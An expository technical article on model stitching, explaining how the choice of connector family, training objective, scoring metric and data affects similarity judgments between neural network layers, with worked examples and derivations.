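# Stitching connectors: how the choice of transformation, training objective and data shapes similarity verdicts between neural networks

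## What a stitching connector is and what has to be chosen

Model stitching is a method for comparing the internal workings of two trained neural networks. A researcher cuts both networks in two, joins the first part of one to the last part of the other through a small adjustable map, called the connector, and measures how well the joined network does the original task. Most papers use the term "stitching layer" for the connector. If the joined network does nearly as well as the network that supplied the last part, researchers usually take this to mean that the two networks compute compatible intermediate results.

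Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the technique in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Two groups then independently turned it into a test of similarity: Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, and Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. All three studies used image models, as does most later work. *NinaXander* (2026) is an exception that joins recurrent and Transformer language models through a shared intermediate space.

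### Layers, activations and coordinates

A feedforward network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit that produces one of these numbers is a neuron, and the number is its activation. For a given input, a layer's activations form a vector. The layer's representation is the rule that maps each input to its vector. In practice, it is a table of these vectors for a sample of inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron.

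Ordinary training does not fix the order of the columns. For example, suppose a network takes a single number $x$ as input, has two hidden neurons $a_1=\max(0,x)$ and $a_2=\max(0,x-1)$, and outputs $3a_1-5a_2$. The input 2 gives the activations $(2,1)$ and the output $3\cdot 2-5\cdot 1=1$. A second network has the same neurons and output weights, both in the opposite order. For the same input, its activations are $(1,2)$ and its output is $-5\cdot 1+3\cdot 2=1$. The two networks agree on every input, but applying the second network's output weights to the first network's activations gives $-5\cdot 2+3\cdot 1=-7$. Swapping the two activations first restores the correct output, so the swap is a simple example of a connector.

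The same holds at any size, because the next layer adds up contributions from the neurons and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the general form. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights before and after a hidden layer, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that treats every neuron alike, and $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

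$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)=(W_2P^{-1})\,\sigma(PW_1x).$$

A layer of only ten neurons has more than 3.6 million such orderings. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights (and its constant term, if it has one) and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged, although it doubles the neuron's activation.

When the next step is purely linear, there is even more freedom, because any invertible matrix applied to the activations can be cancelled by its inverse in the following weights. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this to a small network trained on handwritten digits. The predictions stayed the same on every test image, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors, which depends only on the angle between them, changed by 0.13 on average. A raw comparison of activations can therefore pick up differences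 that don't affect what the network computes.

Two separately trained networks will not be exact reorderings of each other, and passing activations directly from one to the other fails just as badly for them. When Lenc and Vedaldi tried this with two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate exceeded 99%.

### Building the stitched network

The notation follows Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. The source network is $f$ and the target network is $g$. The function $f_{\le i}$ runs the first $i$ layers of $f$ in sequence, $g_{\le j}$ runs the first $j$ layers of $g$, and $g_{>j}$ runs the remaining layers of $g$. The intact target network is then $g=g_{>j}\circ g_{\le j}$, where $\circ$ means that the function on the right runs first.

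An input $x$ enters the source layers, which produce the activations $f_{\le i}(x)$. The connector $T_\theta$ maps these to a vector of the size that layer $j$ of the target network normally produces. (The two layers may have different numbers of neurons.) The receiving part $g_{>j}$ takes that vector and computes the output. Altogether the stitched network is

$$h_\theta=g_{>j}\circ T_\theta\circ f_{\le i}.$$

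The weights of $f_{\le i}$ and $g_{>j}$ stay frozen, and only the connector's parameters, $\theta$, are fitted. The early layers of the target network, $g_{\le j}$, are not used in the computation, though their activations remain useful as a reference. In the two-neuron example, $T$ is the matrix that swaps the two coordinates, and $h$ reproduces $g$ exactly.

Freezing matters because the test is meant to assess the existing layers. Bansal and colleagues considered plugging in the source layers and retraining everything after them. With so many trainable layers, the network can perform well almost regardless of what those layers receive, and in their experiments this retraining could fail to distinguish a trained source network from a random one. Their compromise between full retraining and no connector is a small connector between frozen parts.

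### Two ways of fitting the connector

The first is task-loss training. The researcher runs labelled examples $(x,y)$ through the whole stitched network and adjusts $\theta$ by gradient descent to make the answers right:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The error signal travels back through the frozen receiving part to the connector. A common variant replaces the label $y$ with the target network's output probabilities $g(x)$, so that the stitched network learns to imitate the target network, including its mistakes. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both and found the results highly correlated. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding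 Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that the two can give different results, and treat them separately.

Direct matching leaves the task out. It asks the connector to reproduce the target network's activations at the join:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big\|T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))-g_{\le j}(x)\big\|\Big],$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. No labels appear in the formula, and neither does the receiving part. In practice researchers usually minimise the squared distance, which for a linear or affine connector is a least-squares problem with an exact solution.

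The two objectives can favour different connectors. Suppose the target network in the example had a third hidden neuron whose output weight was zero. Direct matching would penalise every error on that neuron, while task-loss training would penalise none of them. Task-loss training also permits connectors whose output vectors never occur in the target network itself, as long as the final answers are right.

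### Scoring the result

Relative accuracy is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the target network's accuracy. The stitching penalty is a difference instead of a ratio. Bansal and colleagues define it through the best connector available in a transformation family $\mathcal{S}$, the set of maps from which the connector may come:

$$\text{penalty}=\inf_{T\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}(g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i})-\mathcal{L}(g).$$

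$\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ now stands for a network's loss or error rate on the whole task, and $\inf$ for the lowest value that any member of the family can reach or approach.

In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments, the target network, AlexNet, had an error rate of 43% on ImageNet. When another ImageNet network supplied the layers up to the fourth convolutional layer, the error was 46%, a penalty of 3 percentage points and a relative accuracy of 54/57, or about 0.95. When a network trained to recognise scenes supplied the layers up to the fifth, the error rose to 65%, a penalty of 22 points and a relative accuracy of about 0.61. The penalty is negative if the stitched network beats the target, as it did when Bansal and colleagues plugged layers trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000.

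Training may not reach the infimum in the definition, because gradient descent may settle on a poor connector when a better one exists. Measured performance is therefore only a lower bound on the performance the family can achieve, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out, and a bad score may only show that the search failed. A good score shows that the family contains a working connector, but not that the two layers hold the same information. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) repeats this caution in describing stitching as a task-dependent test of compatibility.

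Accuracy also hides which examples a network gets right. Two networks that are each correct 90% of the time can fail on entirely different inputs, and then they give the same answer on at most 80% of them. Agreement with the target's predictions addresses this. The simplest version is the share of inputs on which $h$ and $g$ choose the same class. Athanasiadis and colleagues use a finer one, which compares the full lists of class probabilities:

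$$\text{agreement}(x)=\frac{g(x)^\top h(x)}{\max\big(g(x)^\top g(x),\;h(x)^\top h(x)\big)}.$$

The numerator is the sum, over all classes, of the product of the two networks' probabilities. If the target network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the stitched network gives 0.6 and 0.4, both predict the first class, but the agreement is $0.58/0.82$, or about 0.71. The score is the average agreement over the test inputs.

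Relative accuracy, stitching penalty and agreement all look at outputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, call this functional similarity, and contrast it with representational similarity, which looks at activations inside the networks. Explained variance, or $R^2$, belongs to the second kind. With $\bar b$ for the target network's average activation vector at the join, it is

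$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_x\|T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))-g_{\le j}(x)\|^2}{\sum_x\|g_{\le j}(x)-\bar b\|^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the connector reproduces the target's activations exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always outputting their average. Csiszárik and colleagues define the score for the best linear map, but the formula applies to any connector. A connector trained on the task can score below zero, because its training does not keep its output close to the target's activations.

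Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no connector at all. Let $A$ and $B$ be the tables of source and target activations for the same inputs, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|B^\top A\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect it asks whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reordering the neurons does not affect it, so the two small networks above score exactly 1. But CKA takes no account of what the receiving part uses. Bansal and colleagues observe that adding a thousand random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, while a connector can simply discard them. Csiszárik and colleagues made the same point by self-stitching, that is, by joining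 a network to itself. They trained the connector to keep accuracy high while pushing CKA down, and CKA fell below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged.

### What the definition leaves open

None of these formulas specifies which maps belong in $\mathcal{S}$. A family of reorderings would match the two small networks above, but not two networks whose activations differ by a rotation. Affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant vector, would match both pairs, and nonlinear maps can match more. The choice of family can decide the verdict. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels or text, to SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text. When stitched at layer 2 of 24, the combined network classified satellite images with 26.1% accuracy using a linear connector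 and 51.7% using a small nonlinear one.

An image network's activations usually form a grid with a vector at each position, and a Transformer has a vector for each token (an image patch or a piece of text). The standard connector applies the same map to every position or token, so it can mix the neurons at one location but cannot move information between locations. This restriction matters because a map that acts on the whole grid at once could undo a scrambling of the image that the standard connector cannot.

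The two basic options for the training objective are task-loss training and direct matching. Later work adds objectives that compare activations deeper in the receiving part.

The last choice is how much data to use and of what kind. Balogh and Jelasity computed their direct matches from 100 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, then started 30 rounds of task-loss training from the result. Both methods constrain the connector only on the activations that the images used for fitting produce, so two connectors that agree on those activations can differ on all others.

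## How the set of allowed transformations decides what counts as the same

The transformation family $\mathcal S$ affects the stitching penalty only through $\mathcal L^*(\mathcal S)$, the lowest loss that any of its connectors can reach. Two short arguments about this loss explain most of how the choice of family affects the penalty.

### Larger families and invariance

If every map in $\mathcal S$ also belongs to a larger family $\mathcal S'$, then $\mathcal L^*(\mathcal S')\le\mathcal L^*(\mathcal S)$, because a search over $\mathcal S'$ includes every connector in $\mathcal S$, so widening the family can make two layers look more alike but can't make them look less alike.

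Klabunde and colleagues' survey orders the usual families of transformations from most to least restrictive. Permutations only reorder the neurons. Orthogonal maps include permutations, rotations and reflections, and preserve all distances between activation vectors. Invertible linear maps can also stretch some directions more than others, and affine maps add a constant vector. If every map is allowed, the test rules out almost nothing. Lenc and Vedaldi pointed out that if the input can be recovered from the source activations, a perfect connector always exists, because it can recover the input and then run the target network's early layers on it. The existence of a map therefore tells us little unless we also know how simple the map is.

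The other argument concerns groups. A family is a group if it contains the identity, if applying two members in sequence gives another member, and if every member has an inverse in the family. Suppose $\mathcal S$ is a group and someone applies one of its members, $Q$, to the source activations before the connector sees them. Then

$$\inf_{T\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(g_{>j}\circ T\circ Q\circ f_{\le i})=\inf_{T'\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(g_{>j}\circ T'\circ f_{\le i}),$$

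because $T'=T\circ Q$ runs through the whole family as $T$ does. (To obtain a particular $T'$, take $T=T'\circ Q^{-1}$.) With orthogonal connectors, for example, stitching cannot distinguish a source layer from a rotated copy of it.

The proof needs less than a full group. It is enough that composing any connector with $Q$ or with $Q^{-1}$ gives another connector in the family. Several common families are not groups but pass this weaker test:

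- Maps of rank at most $k$ squeeze the activations through $k$ numbers. If $k$ is smaller than the layer's width, the identity is missing, so even self-stitching can fail. But multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change a map's rank, so the verdict still ignores every invertible linear change to the source.
- Small nonlinear networks of the form $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+c_1)+c_2$ mostly have no inverse, and chaining two of them gives a deeper network. The first weight matrix and constant can nevertheless absorb any invertible affine change to the source.
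- The full set of affine maps includes some that collapse everything to a point, which have no inverse. It keeps the same invariance as the small networks.

A penalty on the size of the weights spoils this, because absorbing $Q$ changes that size.

If someone transforms the target's activations by $Q$ and undoes the change in the next layer's weights, the lowest task loss over a group does not change, by the same argument. The result of direct matching can change, because it measures distances in the target's coordinates, and stretching an axis changes how much errors along it count. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) notes that the $R^2$ of a linear regression is unaffected by invertible linear changes to the predicting layer but not to the predicted one. For a true distance between layers, which is the same in both directions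 and obeys the triangle inequality, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) requires the family to be a group of distance-preserving maps. The linear families that qualify are the group of orthogonal maps and the groups inside it, such as the permutations.

### A worked example with four points

Suppose a source layer has two neurons, and four inputs produce the activations $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The target layer stretches the first axis by a factor of 3 and then rotates the result by 45 degrees. How much of the target's variance can direct matching explain?

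The target's activation vectors have a squared length of 10. The best orthogonal connector is the 45-degree rotation, which leaves each point 2 units short along the stretched axis. The squared error is therefore 4, and $R^2=1-4/10=0.60$. If the connector can also scale all activations by a single factor, the best factor is 2. Each point then misses by 1 unit along both axes, for a squared error of 2 and an $R^2$ of 0.80. An affine connector copies the target exactly. Permutations have the largest error, about 6.34 for the better of the two, which keeps the neurons in their original order.

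| Family | $R^2$, source to target | $R^2$, target to source |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 0.37 | −2.17 |
| Orthogonal maps | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Orthogonal maps with one scale factor | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Affine maps | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column swaps the two layers. The orthogonal error is still 4, as Williams and colleagues' symmetry result requires, but the layer to be predicted now has a squared length of only 2. Since a rotation cannot shrink the larger activations, the connector does worse than a constant guess unless it is also allowed a single scale factor.

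Any group that contains the orthogonal maps and a separate scale factor for each neuron contains every invertible linear map, as Kornblith and colleagues explain. This is because every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection. Separate scale factors therefore don't provide an intermediate level between "one scale factor" and "all invertible linear maps".

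Now replace the target by a single neuron that outputs the product of the two source coordinates. It is 1 for $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and $-1$ for the other two points. The product has zero correlation with each coordinate, so the best affine connector is a constant and explains none of the variance. A network with two hidden ReLU neurons explains all of it:

$$a_1a_2=\max(0,a_1+a_2)+\max(0,-a_1-a_2)-1.$$

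The family of allowed transformations determines whether this target counts as entirely different from the source or entirely predictable from it. No family helps predict the source from the target. The product is the same for $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so no function of it can separate them, and the best guess for both source coordinates is always zero.

### Stitching loss as usable information

Information theory has a way to describe such cases. Shannon's mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer to a set of predictors $\mathcal V$. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest average log loss that any of these predictors achieves,

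$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{p\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log p[x](y)\big],$$

and usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers that loss:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

An encrypted message, for example, has the same Shannon information as the plain text, but a language-processing program can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. Computation can therefore create usable information, but not Shannon information.

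Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, apply the idea to stitching. Let $Z_1$ be the source activations and $Z_2$ the target activations. The permitted predictors are the frozen receiving part applied to $Z_2$, and the same receiving part applied to $Z_1$ through any connector in $\mathcal S$. Their Proposition 4.2 states that, with cross-entropy as the loss,

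$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=\max\big(0,\ \mathcal L^*(\mathcal S)-\mathcal L(g)\big).$$

The left side is the usable information about the label that $Z_2$ adds for someone who already has $Z_1$, and the right side is the stitching penalty, with negative values set to zero. The lowest loss with $Z_1$ alone is $\mathcal L^*(\mathcal S)$. With both layers available, a predictor may use either one but cannot combine them, so the lowest loss is the smaller of $\mathcal L^*(\mathcal S)$ and $\mathcal L(g)$. Subtracting this second loss from the first gives the right side.

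Much of this follows from how Almudévar and Ortega choose the predictors, but the result does show that the penalty measures what one receiving part can use through one family of connectors. For direct matching, they use the $R^2$ of the best map in the family. By the same nesting argument, enlarging the family cannot lower this $R^2$ (their Proposition 4.5).

They also draw two stronger conclusions. The first is that, if connectors are unrestricted and each receiving part makes the best possible use of its own network's activations, stitching is perfect in both directions exactly when the two layers have the same information about the label. The second, Proposition 4.7, is that similarity on a fine-grained task carries over to any coarser task whose labels follow from the fine ones, as "animal" follows from "dog".

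Neither conclusion follows from equal average losses alone. Suppose a task has four equally common classes: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The target layer outputs $(\text{colour},0)$, with colour coded as $\pm1$, and the source layer outputs $(\text{shape},0)$, with shape coded the same way. The target's receiving part would use the second coordinate to determine shape, but that coordinate is always zero, so the target network identifies the colour and assigns equal probability to the two shapes. Its accuracy is 50% and its loss is $\ln 2$. A connector that swaps the two coordinates moves the source's shape signal to the second coordinate. The stitched network then identifies the shape and assigns equal probability to the two colours, which gives the same accuracy and loss. The same swap works in the other direction if the source's receiving part would use its second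 coordinate to determine colour.

The penalty is zero in both directions, yet the layers share no information. When the task is only to name the colour, the target network is always right and the stitched network is right half the time. The example is contrived, but it shows that a zero penalty does not guarantee similarity on a coarser task. That similarity does follow if the stitched network gives the same class probabilities as the target network on every input, because the probability of "red" is the sum of the probabilities of "red square" and "red circle". Measuring agreement between the two networks' outputs would therefore detect the failure that relative accuracy misses.

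### Testing both directions

A connector that works from source to target shows only that the source has what the target's receiving part needs, and the source may have much more. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of two successive layers in one network. The earlier layer always stitches into the later one if the family includes the network's own map between them, but stitching the later layer into the earlier one can fail if that map discards information, as the product of the two coordinates does above. They therefore run the test both ways and keep the lower score.

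Bansal and colleagues regard the asymmetry of stitching as an advantage because it can show that one representation is better than another. When they stitched ResNet-18 image networks of different widths, layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but not vice versa. CKA gave similarities of 0.7 to 0.9 between layers of the narrowest and widest networks, but it is symmetric by design and so cannot show which layers are better.

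Some pairs do give nearly symmetric results. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports tests on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions and so allow an agent to plan. On two simulated navigation tasks, pairs of models that both planned well, such as those based on the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP, recovered nearly the same performance in either direction.

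### Evidence from 12,459 layer pairs

Almudévar and Ortega tested their framework on 58 image models with 14 architectures, using data that ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers. Convolutional networks were compared only with each other, as were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The tests did not include Transformers or language models.

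Stitching was often asymmetric. The difference in relative accuracy between the two directions clustered around zero, but many pairs lay far from it.

For direct matching, they compared orthogonal maps, orthogonal maps with one scale factor, and affine maps. The $R^2$ rose in that order for every pair of layers. An exact search would always give this order, so the result mainly confirms that the fitting worked. For convolutional networks, the "orthogonal" maps were only approximately orthogonal, because training penalised departures from orthogonality but did not rule them out.

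Almudévar and Ortega also asked whether measures that need no connector track one of these families. For the MLPs, the $R^2$ of the best orthogonal map with one scale factor accounted for 93.7% of the variation in CKA and 91.2% of the variation in representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how the two layers rank the distances between pairs of inputs. It accounted for only 65.0% of the variation in SVCCA, which first discards each layer's weakest directions and then looks for correlated ones among the rest. The four-point example fits this pattern, with a linear CKA of 0.78, close to the 0.80 for orthogonal maps with one scale factor. Almudévar and Ortega have no proof of this link and present it as a hypothesis with empirical support.

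Almudévar and Ortega tested the claim about coarser tasks on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They kept the source and target layers the same and trained a new linear output layer for the 20 groups. In these networks, relative accuracy on the broad groups was almost always at least as high as on the fine classes, although equal losses do not guarantee this. The rare exceptions, which they attribute to noise in the optimisation, occurred among pairs that already scored very well.

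Finally, they asked how often stitching succeeds when activations match closely. They counted a relative accuracy above 0.95 as success. As $R^2$ approached 1, the share of successful pairs approached 100% in all three families. Many pairs with a low $R^2$ also succeeded, so successful stitching does not require closely matching activations.

This can happen with the four points if the output of the target's receiving part depends only on whether the sum of its two inputs is positive. In the target network that sum is $3\sqrt2\,a_1$, and after the orthogonal connector it is $\sqrt2\,a_1$. The sign is the same, so every answer is right, although $R^2$ is only 0.60.

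How successful a stitch looks also depends on the score. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) reports an example from particle physics, where networks called jet taggers pick out interesting sprays of particles from a large background. The experiment fed the activations of one tagger, Lund-ParT, into the later layers of another, ParT. CKA between the two rose from 0.76 at shallow joins to 0.93 at deep ones, while the retained AUC, which reflects how well the stitched network ranks signal above background, stayed close to 0.99. Judged by AUC, the networks look almost perfectly compatible at every depth, but the stitched network's background rejection, the number of background jets it discards for each one it lets through, stayed below half of ParT's own.

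### From close activations to a small stitching loss

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a bound on how much harm imperfect matching can do. They assume a linear connector, a squared-error loss and a receiving part that is $\kappa$-Lipschitz, meaning that moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most $\kappa$ times that distance. Let $\tilde A$ be the mean squared error of the best linear map from source to target activations, and let $R_g$ and $R_h$ be the mean squared errors of the target network and the best stitched network on the task. Then

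$$R_h\le R_g+\kappa^2\tilde A+2\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A R_g}.$$

The right side is a perfect square, so the bound is the same as

$$\sqrt{R_h}\le\sqrt{R_g}+\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}.$$

The stitched network's error on an input is the target network's error plus the difference between the two networks' outputs, and that difference is at most $\kappa$ times the mismatch at the join.

When the activations match exactly, $\tilde A=0$ and the best stitched network does at least as well as the target. For imperfect matches the bound can be very loose. The factors of successive layers multiply, so if each of ten remaining layers can double a distance, $\kappa$ may be as large as 1,024. With a typical mismatch of 0.001, the bound then guarantees only that the typical output error grows by no more than about 1. A large $\tilde A$ also doesn't imply a large stitching loss.

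Insulla and colleagues express $\tilde A$ in terms of kernel alignment, the group of measures to which CKA belongs. $\tilde A$ differs from CKA because CKA gives more weight to source directions with high variance, while a linear connector can rescale them freely. In the four-point example, $\tilde A$ is zero although CKA is 0.78. A similar bound holds for larger families of transformations, with $\tilde A$ replaced by the smallest matching error in the family.

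When the receiving part is just the final linear layer, with matrix $W$, and the connector $T$ is also linear, the stitched network computes $WT$ times the source activations. If the rows of $W$ are independent, a suitable $T$ can make $WT$ equal to any matrix of the right size. The stitched network is then the best linear readout of the source, and the target network has no influence on the result. A good score therefore shows that the source layer is useful for the task, whether or not it resembles the target layer.

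### Why a larger family can score worse in practice

The nesting argument applies to the best connector in each family, measured by its loss over the whole distribution of inputs. Real experiments fit a connector to a sample, using an imperfect search, and often report accuracy instead of loss. Each of these differences can make a larger family score worse than a smaller one it contains.

Finite data is the most familiar cause. Suppose the target is the product of the two source coordinates, and an affine connector is fitted without the point $(-1,-1)$. The map $a_1+a_2-1$ is exactly right on the other three points, but at the missing point it gives $-3$ instead of 1. The best constant fit to the same three points is $-1/3$, which misses by much less. Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version of the problem. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples and its activation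 vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can fit any target on those examples. A similarity score unchanged by invertible linear maps therefore gives the same value to every such representation.

Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound grows with the family's ability to fit random noise, and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ examples. Lenc and Vedaldi ran into the same problem in 2014, when they fitted maps to predict how hand-designed image features change as the image rotates or changes size. With 1,000 training images and about a million parameters, unrestricted least squares overfitted badly. Maps that used only a few input features for each output did much better on new images.

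Gradient descent may also settle on a worse connector in the larger family than in the smaller one. Training can start from the smaller family's best connector to avoid starting from a worse one. Sometimes the supposedly larger family does not contain the smaller one. A nonlinear connector with a hidden layer narrower than its input and output cannot reproduce a full-rank affine map, however many parameters it has elsewhere. Adding an affine map in parallel fixes this.

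Allowing a larger family of connectors can lower the stitched network's accuracy, because training minimises loss instead of maximising accuracy. Suppose that, with one connector, the stitched network gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on each of three two-class examples. It gets all three right, with an average loss of 0.67. With another connector, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.49, so the average loss is only 0.24, but one example is wrong. If only the larger family contains the second connector, training will select it, and accuracy will fall from 100% to 67%.

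### Choosing a family

Kornblith and colleagues argue for orthogonal maps with one scale factor. Rotating a layer's activations does not affect how gradient descent trains a linear model on them, but stretching some directions does, because gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions. A score that allows arbitrary stretching discards this common structure. Affine maps can be justified on the grounds that the next layer could undo the stretching without changing the output. Orthogonal maps are therefore suited to testing whether training produced the same geometry, and affine maps to testing whether a later layer could use the same content.

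Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose choosing the family of allowed transformations by experiment. The first step is to take a population whose members ought to count as the same, such as several mice, or several copies of one network trained from different random seeds. The next is to find the strictest family that maps between those members as accurately as possible. That family is then used, in both directions, to compare an outside network or brain with the population. The paper uses direct matching to compare artificial networks with brains, but the idea also applies to stitching.

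One study tested different transformations between copies of an image network used as a model of the mouse visual system. Pairing individual neurons was too strict and often failed to identify the same layer in two copies. A seven-layer nonlinear network predicted activations very well but made different layers harder to tell apart. Linear regression predicted the activations after the image network's nonlinear function only moderately well, although the values before that function were almost linearly related across copies.

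This suggested a family between the linear maps and the seven-layer network. Each map in the family undoes the nonlinear function (softplus, a smooth, invertible version of ReLU), applies a linear map, then applies the function again. These maps predicted the other copy's activations about as accurately as the seven-layer network and were better at separating different layers. Chaining two of them cancels the inner softplus and its inverse, leaving another map of the same form. If the linear step is also invertible, the family is therefore a nonlinear group, and the invariance argument applies to it in full.

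## Orthogonal, linear, affine, low-rank and sparse connectors

A connector from any of these five families multiplies the source activations by a matrix $M$, and an affine one also adds a constant vector. Let $A$ and $B$ again be the tables of source and target activations, but without the column means subtracted. The connector turns $A$ into $AM$, where column $j$ of $M$ lists how much of each source neuron goes into target neuron $j$. Direct matching chooses $M$ to minimise $\|AM-B\|_F$, which has a closed-form solution for most of the families.

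The main tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any matrix as $USV^\top$. Within each of $U$ and $V$, the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. $S$ is diagonal, and its diagonal entries, called the singular values, are zero or positive. For a square connector, $U$ and $V$ give the two rotations or reflections described earlier, and the singular values are the stretch factors between them. An unrestricted linear map can have any singular values, an orthogonal map has all of them equal to 1, and a map of rank $k$ has exactly $k$ that are nonzero. Sparsity restricts the individual entries of $M$ rather than its singular values.

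### Linear and affine maps

The best unrestricted linear map is

$$M_{\mathrm{LS}}=A^\dagger B,$$

where $A^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. If $A=USV^\top$, then $A^\dagger=VS^\dagger U^\top$, and $S^\dagger$ contains the reciprocals of the nonzero singular values. When no source neuron is a linear combination of the others, this equals the textbook formula $(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$. When there are fewer inputs than neurons, many matrices fit equally well, and the pseudoinverse picks the one with the smallest sum of squared entries.

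The reciprocals make this family risky. A source direction that hardly varies has a small singular value, so the formula may multiply it by a very large number to explain a little more of the target. On new inputs, the same multiplication amplifies noise.

A linear map always sends zero to zero, which is awkward for ReLU activations because they are never negative and so usually have a positive average. Suppose a source neuron takes the values 1 and 3, and the target neuron takes 0 and 2. The best multiplier is 0.6, which gives 0.6 and 1.8 and an $R^2$ of 0.80, whereas subtracting 1 would match the target exactly. To allow such shifts, Csiszárik and colleagues append a column of ones to $A$ before computing the pseudoinverse. The last row of the resulting matrix is the constant vector. Subtracting the column means from both tables, fitting a linear map and adding the target's means back gives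 the same connector.

A close affine match shows that every target neuron is nearly a weighted sum of source neurons plus a constant. It doesn't show that the two layers have similar geometry, because the connector may have removed the source's strongest direction and amplified its weakest. A poor match is more informative, because if the best affine map leaves much of the target unexplained, every orthogonal, low-rank or sparse map will too on the same data. The source either lacks the missing information or encodes it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, such as the product of two neurons.

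### Orthogonal maps

An orthogonal connector $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q=I$, so it can rotate and reflect but not stretch. Finding the best one is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Expanding the squared error gives

$$\|AQ-B\|_F^2=\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top A^\top B),$$

and only the last term depends on $Q$. If $A^\top B=USV^\top$, the trace equals $\mathrm{tr}(S\,V^\top Q^\top U)$. The matrix $V^\top Q^\top U$ is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace can be at most the sum of the singular values. It reaches that maximum when

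$$Q=UV^\top.$$

If the connector may also multiply everything by one scale factor, the best factor is the sum of the singular values of $A^\top B$ divided by $\|A\|_F^2$. In the earlier four-point example, the singular values are 12 and 4 and $\|A\|_F^2=8$, so the factor is 2. If the layers have different widths, the formula applies once the narrower table is padded with columns of zeros.

Success with an orthogonal connector is stronger evidence of similarity than success with an affine one, because an orthogonal connector preserves the source's distances and angles. Csiszárik and colleagues found that on the later layers of their convolutional networks, Procrustes connectors, which are orthogonal, gave the same accuracy as unrestricted least-squares connectors, which can also stretch the representation. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the two geometries agreed or the receiving layers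 were insensitive to the difference.

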